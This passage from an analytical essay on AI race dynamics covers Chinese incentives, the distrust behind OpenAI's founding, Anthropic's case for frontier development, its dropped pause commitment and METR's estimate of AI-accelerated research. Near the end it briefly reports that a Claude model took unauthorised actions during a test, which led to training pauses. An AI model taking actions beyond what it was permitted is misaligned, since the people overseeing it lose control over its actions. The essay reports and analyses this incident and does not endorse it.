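One explanation is that Chinese leaders don't think coming second would be so bad. Suppose that being left behind is worth 3 to China instead of 0, because its companies can copy American advances within months. If p is the chance that the United States is racing, holding back is now worth 4(1 − p) + 3p, or 4 − p. Racing is still worth 3 − p, so China does better by holding back even if it is certain that the United States is racing. A shortage of chips could also keep China from racing, as could a belief that the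 Trump administration mainly wants the world to buy American technology.

If this explanation is right, telling China that the United States is racing may do less harm than telling it that the loser will lose everything. In the example, if China is certain that the United States is racing, it will race too if it values being left behind at less than 2. Safety advocates who describe AGI as a source of decisive strategic advantage may therefore be spreading the more dangerous of these two messages. Triolo thought in 2025 that officials in Beijing certainly knew of the idea of decisive strategic advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. Sheehan doubts the idea, and says that specialists in nuclear security find it hard to accept that superintelligence would let one country permanently subdue another.

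Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States do more safety research and share the results, even without an agreement. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would also signal that the United States doesn't want a race, although Chinese officials who see American safety talk as a way to contain China might distrust the offer.

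If China did change course, the National Development and Reform Commission would probably be involved, since it approves AI data centres and tracks the country's computing capacity. Triolo worried that the commission might decide the contest had come down to one or two companies and direct the best chips to them. Such a decision would be much stronger evidence that the state was racing than another speech by an executive or another brief mention in a plan. It still wouldn't show that American talk was the cause, particularly if it followed a major advance by an American or a Chinese company.

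## Did distrust of rivals lead to the founding of OpenAI?

Distrust can also make companies race each other, and OpenAI is the best-documented case. Elon Musk helped found it as a nonprofit in 2015 and later sued it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly abandoning its mission. The lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. The founders wrote the emails while making their decisions, so the emails are better evidence of their motives than speeches, although both sides had reasons to release messages that helped their case.

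In May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims after two hours but did not rule on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). According to Michigan Public (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015 Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world.

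Google had bought DeepMind, a London company led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. DeepMind was openly trying to build AGI, so OpenAI's founders had a real rival, unlike the Americans who feared a German bomb. But they couldn't check how Google would behave if it won. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The published emails don't show what Hassabis had done to justify this distrust.

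Even if nobody could stop AI, a second developer might make it arrive sooner or leave less time to make it safe. In his email, Altman didn't weigh this risk against the benefit of beating Google, though he did want safety to be "a first-class requirement" and promised to support regulation. The belief that nobody can stop AI is also partly self-fulfilling, because every new laboratory adds investors and employees who want to carry on.

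OpenAI had to compete for researchers from the day it launched in December 2015. That day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google or Facebook. OpenAI (2024) says that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

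Musk told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Robert McNamara reasoned similarly about Soviet missiles. Overestimating a rival is sensible if a mistake only wastes money, but dangerous if the rival reacts.

The founders might have started a laboratory anyway. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* argues that Musk would have found some other criticism of the competition, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and think they can do it better than anyone else. The emails can't rule this out. But distrust of Google helped attract money and people. According to the account that the blogger thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #16*, Altman persuaded Musk to contribute by arguing that Google shouldn't be the one to build AI, and programmers took large pay cuts to work for a nonprofit with a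 noble purpose.

### The founders distrust each other

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders thought they needed far more computing power. In July Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 graphics processors. OpenAI had 600, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. The founders had started out wanting a counterweight to Google, but Sutskever's plan was to overtake it. He wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

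They agreed they would need a for-profit company to raise the money, but disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and said he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected to give it up quickly as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, replied that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and said that for the same reason it would be a bad idea to give Musk the power to become a dictator. They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand what he wanted.

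Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, and he left the board in February 2018. According to OpenAI, he said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself at Tesla. Doing so would add a third competitor to a contest he already considered dangerous. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), evidence at the trial showed that Musk had called a young safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting for warning that a race to AGI could be unsafe.

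In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might be making matters worse by helping Google "for free". Sutskever had reported the previous July that DeepMind had already used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures parkour.

That same January, Brockman wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email, he proposed building custom AI hardware and a massive data centre, and growing OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

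### The Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's new plan to lead the world in AI. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and listed three stages for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "Government project", with question marks for the date.

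That summer Altman was already telling American intelligence officials about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and saying that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by thezvi. Asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised to send one official evidence, but never did. Altman told the magazine that he didn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way.

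One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, takes this to mean that Altman made it all up, which goes further than the official's words. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Altman may have been exaggerating the real Chinese plan or repeating a rumour he believed, but he was asking for billions based on a claim he couldn't support.

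No one has shown that this talk started a race. The officials asked for proof, and OpenAI later raised billions from Microsoft instead. It has since invoked China much more in its lobbying.

The New Yorker also described a 2017 idea known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, had presented ways to avoid an arms race. Brockman reportedly suggested instead that OpenAI could make money by playing powers such as China and Russia against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". The plan would have been a deliberate attempt to create the payoffs that make racing the best choice whatever a rival does.

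OpenAI called this account "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. The company said that people discussed ideas only at a high level and that the purpose was to encourage cooperation between nations. Clark now works for a competitor, Anthropic, but The New Yorker says it also reviewed documents from the time. An earlier version of the story, in Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*, was hearsay from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee. Executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Joseph Rotblat's resignation from Los Alamos hadn't slowed the atomic bomb, but OpenAI depended on a few researchers who could easily find other jobs.

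### A promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI worried about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...". It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes the company's restructuring, quotes Brockman as having said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

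The promise was a serious attempt to deal with the problem, because in an assurance game, a laboratory that will reliably drop out of the race near the end gives its rivals less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI would decide for itself which projects were value-aligned, and its founders had started it because they didn't trust the leading project. The Charter also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough. OpenAI was therefore committed to keeping up with the leaders until a suitable project came close to success.

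Microsoft's investment in 2019 put the promise in doubt. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, had put preserving this clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman had agreed. According to The New Yorker, Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. When Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud and then made a colleague confirm it to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this. OpenAI could still have ended its own work or given advice under such a provision, but Microsoft could have blocked a merger, the most complete form of assistance.

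OpenAI's April 2026 principles don't mention the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That conclusion may be too strong, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and a table in Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists the commitment among those that survived the company's restructuring. In the new principles, OpenAI also anticipates working with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But OpenAI has never invoked the clause, even though Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started".

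### More laboratories

Critics see OpenAI's founding as the start of a pattern. Its founders distrusted Google. Musk then fell out with the others and eventually founded xAI, Amodei left in 2020 to found Anthropic, and Sutskever later started a company too. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Sutskever and Amodei had both compiled memos accusing Altman of deception. Each departure produced another company trying to build very powerful AI, usually led by someone who thought the previous one was unsafe.

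I think the critics are right about the pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that each founder made a mistake. If Amodei's account of the Microsoft deal is accurate, he had good reason not to trust OpenAI's promises. Even so, decisions that are reasonable for each founder can leave everyone with more competitors, as in the assurance game. Adding teams also usually raises the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races.

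A new laboratory matters much less if it never gets near the frontier, and one that hires its rival's best researchers may slow the rival down for a while. Sutskever, for example, left Google for OpenAI. Without OpenAI, he and many of his colleagues might have stayed at Google or gone to DeepMind. Google, the leader, would then have been stronger and had fewer competitors close behind it. That could have left more time for safety work if Google had chosen to use its lead that way.

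### Google without ChatGPT

Google knew how to build language models without OpenAI's help. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, in 2017. In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, but by late 2022 it had let the public try only a limited demonstration. Its executives worried that wrong answers would damage the company's reputation, and a chatbot also threatened its profitable search business.

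OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model Google already had. In April it merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Since Google already had a working model and announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, that release clearly made Google willing to release a chatbot sooner.

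How much ChatGPT sped up the underlying research is less clear. Google was spending heavily on AI long before 2022 and would have continued. But before ChatGPT, companies that kept their models in the laboratory had no customers asking for better ones, and investors had no comparable product to invest in. The description of the podcast *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman’s Trust Problem* credits OpenAI with "helping kick [a race] off". That seems fair for the race to release chatbots, though another company might have released a popular one a year or two later. The race to AGI had at least one entrant before OpenAI existed.

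ChatGPT also affected Google without any false report about a rival, because Google could see the product and its users. That effect is therefore a poor example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it shows how a laboratory founded because of such a prophecy can put pressure on everyone else.

### The founders' defence

The founders' main defence is that a single developer would also have been dangerous. Brockman told Wired in 2016 that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check, though he added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose that Google alone would have had a 10% chance of causing a disaster through haste and a 10% chance of abusing its power. If adding a competitor raised the first risk to 15%, founding one would have been a good decision if it cut the second to 3%, but a bad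 one if it cut it only to 7%.

The defence also depends on competitors restraining each other, but an unsafe AI might do its damage before any of them could respond. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its technology openly "may increase the risk to the world". Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as AGI approached, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. OpenAI later became much more secretive, which reduced the risk from sharing its technology but also left competitors less able to check it.

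Altman still makes a version of the argument. In April 2026 he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. But broad access spreads the benefits of AI much more than it spreads control. Hundreds of millions of people can use ChatGPT without any say in how OpenAI trains its next model or when the company releases it.

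The other defence is that OpenAI released its technology early. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman wrote that releasing early versions, so that people could form intuitions about the technology and society could adapt, was one of the company's best decisions. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain had held an AI safety summit and China had started work on an AI law. Governments would probably have moved more slowly if the best models had stayed inside Google, and might then have had to deal with much more capable models at short notice.

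But governments and investors learned from the same release that AI was worth competing for. Altman wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had suddenly made AGI "no longer a crazy thing to consider".

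## Does the race justify Anthropic's building of frontier models?

Dario Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him founded Anthropic, which builds frontier models and sells them under the name Claude. They could instead have campaigned against frontier models or studied other companies' models from a university. They justify their choice by arguing that a careful company can make the AI race less dangerous if it takes part.

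### Three premises

The fullest early version of the argument is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and Amodei has developed it in essays since. It has three premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. A careful developer at the frontier can improve safety research, other companies' practices and the law.
3. Its presence doesn't speed up the others enough to cancel these gains.

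Anthropic has called its decision to build frontier models "a calculated bet". In a passage that the user kouteiheika quoted on the forum Hacker News, the company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

In 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need large models. The worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to study how well their methods work as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

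Amodei calls the hoped-for effect on other companies a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that competitors can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that responsible practices attract talented staff, so other companies copy them to compete for the same people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this. He also thinks that publishing detailed analyses of risk helps the public oversee AI companies.

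He acknowledges "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company has the most influence over the others, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and that its research and example cut this to 18%. The case for Anthropic then fails if the acceleration it causes adds more than 2 percentage points of risk. Nobody can estimate any of these quantities to within 2 points, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

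We can also express the threshold in time. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). Suppose one extra year would halve the risk, from 20% to 10%, and each month contributes equally. Two percentage points then equal 2.4 months of extra time. On these numbers, the case fails if Anthropic has brought dangerous AI forward by more than about ten weeks.

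### Coming regardless, but when?

Anthropic's own history offers a small test of the first premise. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's restraint therefore didn't keep chatbots from the public, but it may have delayed the rush to build them by several months. Even if powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, Anthropic's choices may affect when it arrives.

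In June 2026 Anthropic argued that one laboratory pausing alone would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation the situation requires. A credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and check on one another. Quartz (2026) quotes the company's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Amodei has also said in an interview that rival countries won't stop, and that proposing even a modest slowdown puts him up against trillions of dollars of capital.

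These are good reasons to think that no single company can stop AI, but they don't show that nobody can. Amodei no longer writes as if the pace were fixed. His September essay proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, with help from their governments, and that those governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. If this could work, the claim that AI is coming regardless holds only as long as there is no agreement. Anthropic is trying to bring one about, but it also makes its money from the race that an agreement would end.

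### What other companies copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar document, its Preparedness Framework, that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account. But the British government was also asking companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

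Companies can also copy each other's lax practices. The Future of Life Institute compares AI companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which Axios covered in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Some people think democratic armed forces should have the best AI and would not count this as a decline. But the reversals show that competition can spread a practice whether or not it makes AI safer.

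In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak complained that the document gave no reason to expect other laboratories to pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Matuschak also complained that it ignored the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, and thought these would all favour acceleration. Amodei's story about recruits partly answers the first complaint, but it is his own account and he doesn't say which practices spread this way. The complaint about incentives has become more serious since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

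Anthropic's effect on the law is also disputed. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, says Anthropic has lobbied to weaken safety bills. In 2024 the center's political arm co-sponsored one such bill, California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes that would make it less strict. After legislators adopted some of them, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. The following year Anthropic endorsed a milder California bill, SB 53, which passed. Critics can cite the changes Anthropic sought to SB 1047 as evidence that it watered down a strong bill, though defenders can point to its favorable assessment of the amended version.

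### Near the frontier or in front of it?

None of the four reasons for working with large models requires a company to have the best model. In 2023 Anthropic worried about safety researchers working with systems "far behind the frontier", a problem that a company in second place would avoid. It also wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

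*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, includes a stronger accusation, that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. According to the discussion, Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus in 2024 and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Someone who invested or took a job on that understanding has a reasonable complaint, although an impression is weaker than a promise and the 2023 document contains no promise never to build the best model.

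Anthropic was also telling investors something different in April 2023, a month after publishing its core views, when it was trying to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. Its fundraising deck, obtained by TechCrunch, said that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

This is a nearly pure statement of the race narrative, and OpenAI could have used the same sentence to raise money. The forecast also looks wrong so far, since Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In Anthropic's defence, frontier models cost billions of dollars, and few investors would put that much into a company that planned to come second. But this means the money for being careful at the frontier comes from people who expect Anthropic to win.

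Amodei now says that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. In response, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to join it, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's idea of "the top" is woefully inadequate, so even complete success in spreading it would not justify much acceleration.

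*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* criticizes the founders' earlier work at OpenAI, pointing out that Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3 and that several future Anthropic founders worked on scaling up these models. This bears more on the founders' judgement than on whether they should have started Anthropic, since they would presumably have kept improving OpenAI's models if they had stayed.

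The timing of any acceleration matters too. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, faster progress in 2023 may have done little harm. It would have brought forward both the first models worth studying and the first truly dangerous ones, leaving the interval between them about the same, although governments would have had less time to prepare. Faster progress in 2026 shortens that interval. By Amodei's reasoning, speeding up the field does much more harm now than it did when Anthropic was small.

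### The promise to pause

The most demanding part of the 2023 policy was a promise to pause training if Anthropic's progress outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The duty to pause applied regardless of what other companies were doing.

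On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) said the new version of the policy reinforced what had worked and made its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company now makes safety recommendations for the whole industry, keeps a roadmap of its own safety work, and publishes risk reports, with provision for outside review.

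Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because of its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reasoning as a collective action problem, because the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. An Anthropic executive told Time that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed a similar concern.

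Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to keep its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them.

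That is a fair reading of the policy, but it creates a problem for the race to the top, the theory that other companies would match Anthropic's responsible practices. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because rivals hadn't matched it. They had copied the practice of writing a safety policy and testing models for dangerous abilities, which is a relatively small burden, but not a binding promise to stop, which could make a company lose its lead.

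The change may also have made racing more attractive to everyone else. Restraint in an assurance game depends on trust, and Anthropic had just announced that it could no longer promise to hold back. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called this a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. A company that cites its rivals' behaviour to justify its own gives them a reason to continue. However, this isn't a case of a false belief making itself true, because Anthropic's competitors really were racing.

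Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. Time reported that the company would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If the best companies are only a few months apart, each can sincerely doubt that it is leading, so a condition like this may never apply to any of them.

Within six months, in the summer of 2026, the company nevertheless stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Two incidents had come to light in late July, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test. OpenAI had already announced its own pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping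 altogether. Still, two leading competitors paused within weeks of each other without an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is pointless for one company to slow down alone.

### Twice as fast

From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

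The figure is uncertain, as the range of estimates shows:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of a standard capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

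Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons why the last figure is lower: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

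In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this study, calculated what a doubling in the pace of progress would imply about researchers' productivity. Models improve through both more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps two to three times as fast allowing for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so Cotra assumed that their progress rises only with the square root of their labour. Their labour must then have become four to nine times as productive. Since good ideas get harder to find, Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

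METR measured Anthropic's speed but not its effect on competitors, and a company could in principle double its pace in secret without affecting them. But Anthropic releases many of its models, so its competitors can see how quickly they improve. A rival that learns from METR that AI can double the pace of research also has a reason to try it. The study therefore doesn't refute the third premise, but it makes the premise harder to believe than it was before Anthropic released Claude.

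METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A company worried about speeding up its rivals should withhold such information, but a company protecting its lead would do the same. Either way, the public can't check the evidence, although Amodei had said that sharing detailed analyses of risk was part of the race to the top.

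An earlier report by Anthropic makes this a practical problem. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a private version, which METR read, that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty, but Anthropic's safety policy set a factor of 2 as the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress".

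METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

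### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, even though it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

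The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and a co-founder of xAI also signed. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the signatories rarely agree but are all alarmed by a company that mistakes "its own dominance" for the good of everyone.

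A coalition this broad probably doesn't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement objects to "self-serving regulation", an objection that people who want few rules for AI can endorse. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the centre's own announcement criticised Anthropic for weakening safety bills, which is a complaint about too little regulation. Both charges could be true of a company that favours rules that mainly burden its competitors. But we can't tell from a signature which of the charges the signatory believes, and a few signatories run or have founded AI companies themselves.

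Two of the charges are well supported. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and METR's study shows that the company is using AI to speed up AI development. The claim about safety branding is harder to assess, because a company that sincerely cared about safety would also mention it to investors and recruits, and the race to the top is meant to work through such appeals.

Outsiders who speak well of Anthropic usually compare it with its competitors. It came first of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer index and led five of the six categories, but its grade was only a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The institute's founder, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement, which is consistent with the ranking because the safest company in a dangerous industry can still be unsafe. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating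 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, praised Anthropic for giving METR access. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

Amodei's essay of 30 November is the company's fullest defence since the statement. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission, and that its record vindicated the strategy. He also announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after dozens of earlier transfers.

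This is a real loss, but a modest one compared with METR's estimate. If Anthropic works at twice its old pace but makes no progress for six weeks, it still makes about 1.8 years' worth of its earlier progress in a year. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement. One day's trading can have many causes, but investors don't seem to punish a company for short delays.

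Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference gives some idea of how cautious the company thinks it can be while its competitors are not required to wait.

### Could the argument ever justify stopping?

Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023, the company had similarly described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and said its job would then be to prove this and sound the alarm. If the problem were only nearly unsolvable, it might instead support halting progress while safety research continued. It added that it should act as though it might be in such a scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it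 wasn't.

The argument for staying at the frontier doesn't get weaker as AI gets more dangerous. Suppose a careful company always removes a tenth of the risk. Its presence then lowers a 20% risk by 2 percentage points and a 60% risk by 6, so bad news about AI looks like a reason to stay. But the harm from acceleration probably grows too, so the news may not change whether staying does more good than harm. To justify leaving, the company would need evidence that it has little influence or that it speeds up its rivals a great deal. It is poorly placed to judge either, since nobody likes to conclude that their work makes no difference or does harm.

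Stopping might also influence others. Suppose that if Anthropic announced that frontier AI was too dangerous and shut down its training runs, there would be a 10% chance of an international agreement that cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Stopping would then reduce the risk by 1.5 percentage points on average. Staying reduces it by 2 points minus whatever risk acceleration adds, so stopping would be better if acceleration added more than half a point. Anthropic's view in June that a lone pause would only change who leads amounts to putting the 10% close to zero. This may be right for an unexplained pause, but it is less obvious if a company with Anthropic's reputation and data published evidence that it could not control its own models.

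The 2023 policy was valuable because it set out in advance the circumstances in which Anthropic would have to stop. Anthropic's leaders now have more discretion to decide at the time, with competitors close behind and shareholders to answer to. Anthropic has agreed to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access much like an employee's. They could partly compensate for the leaders' added discretion if they can publish what they find.

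### The same argument in other hands

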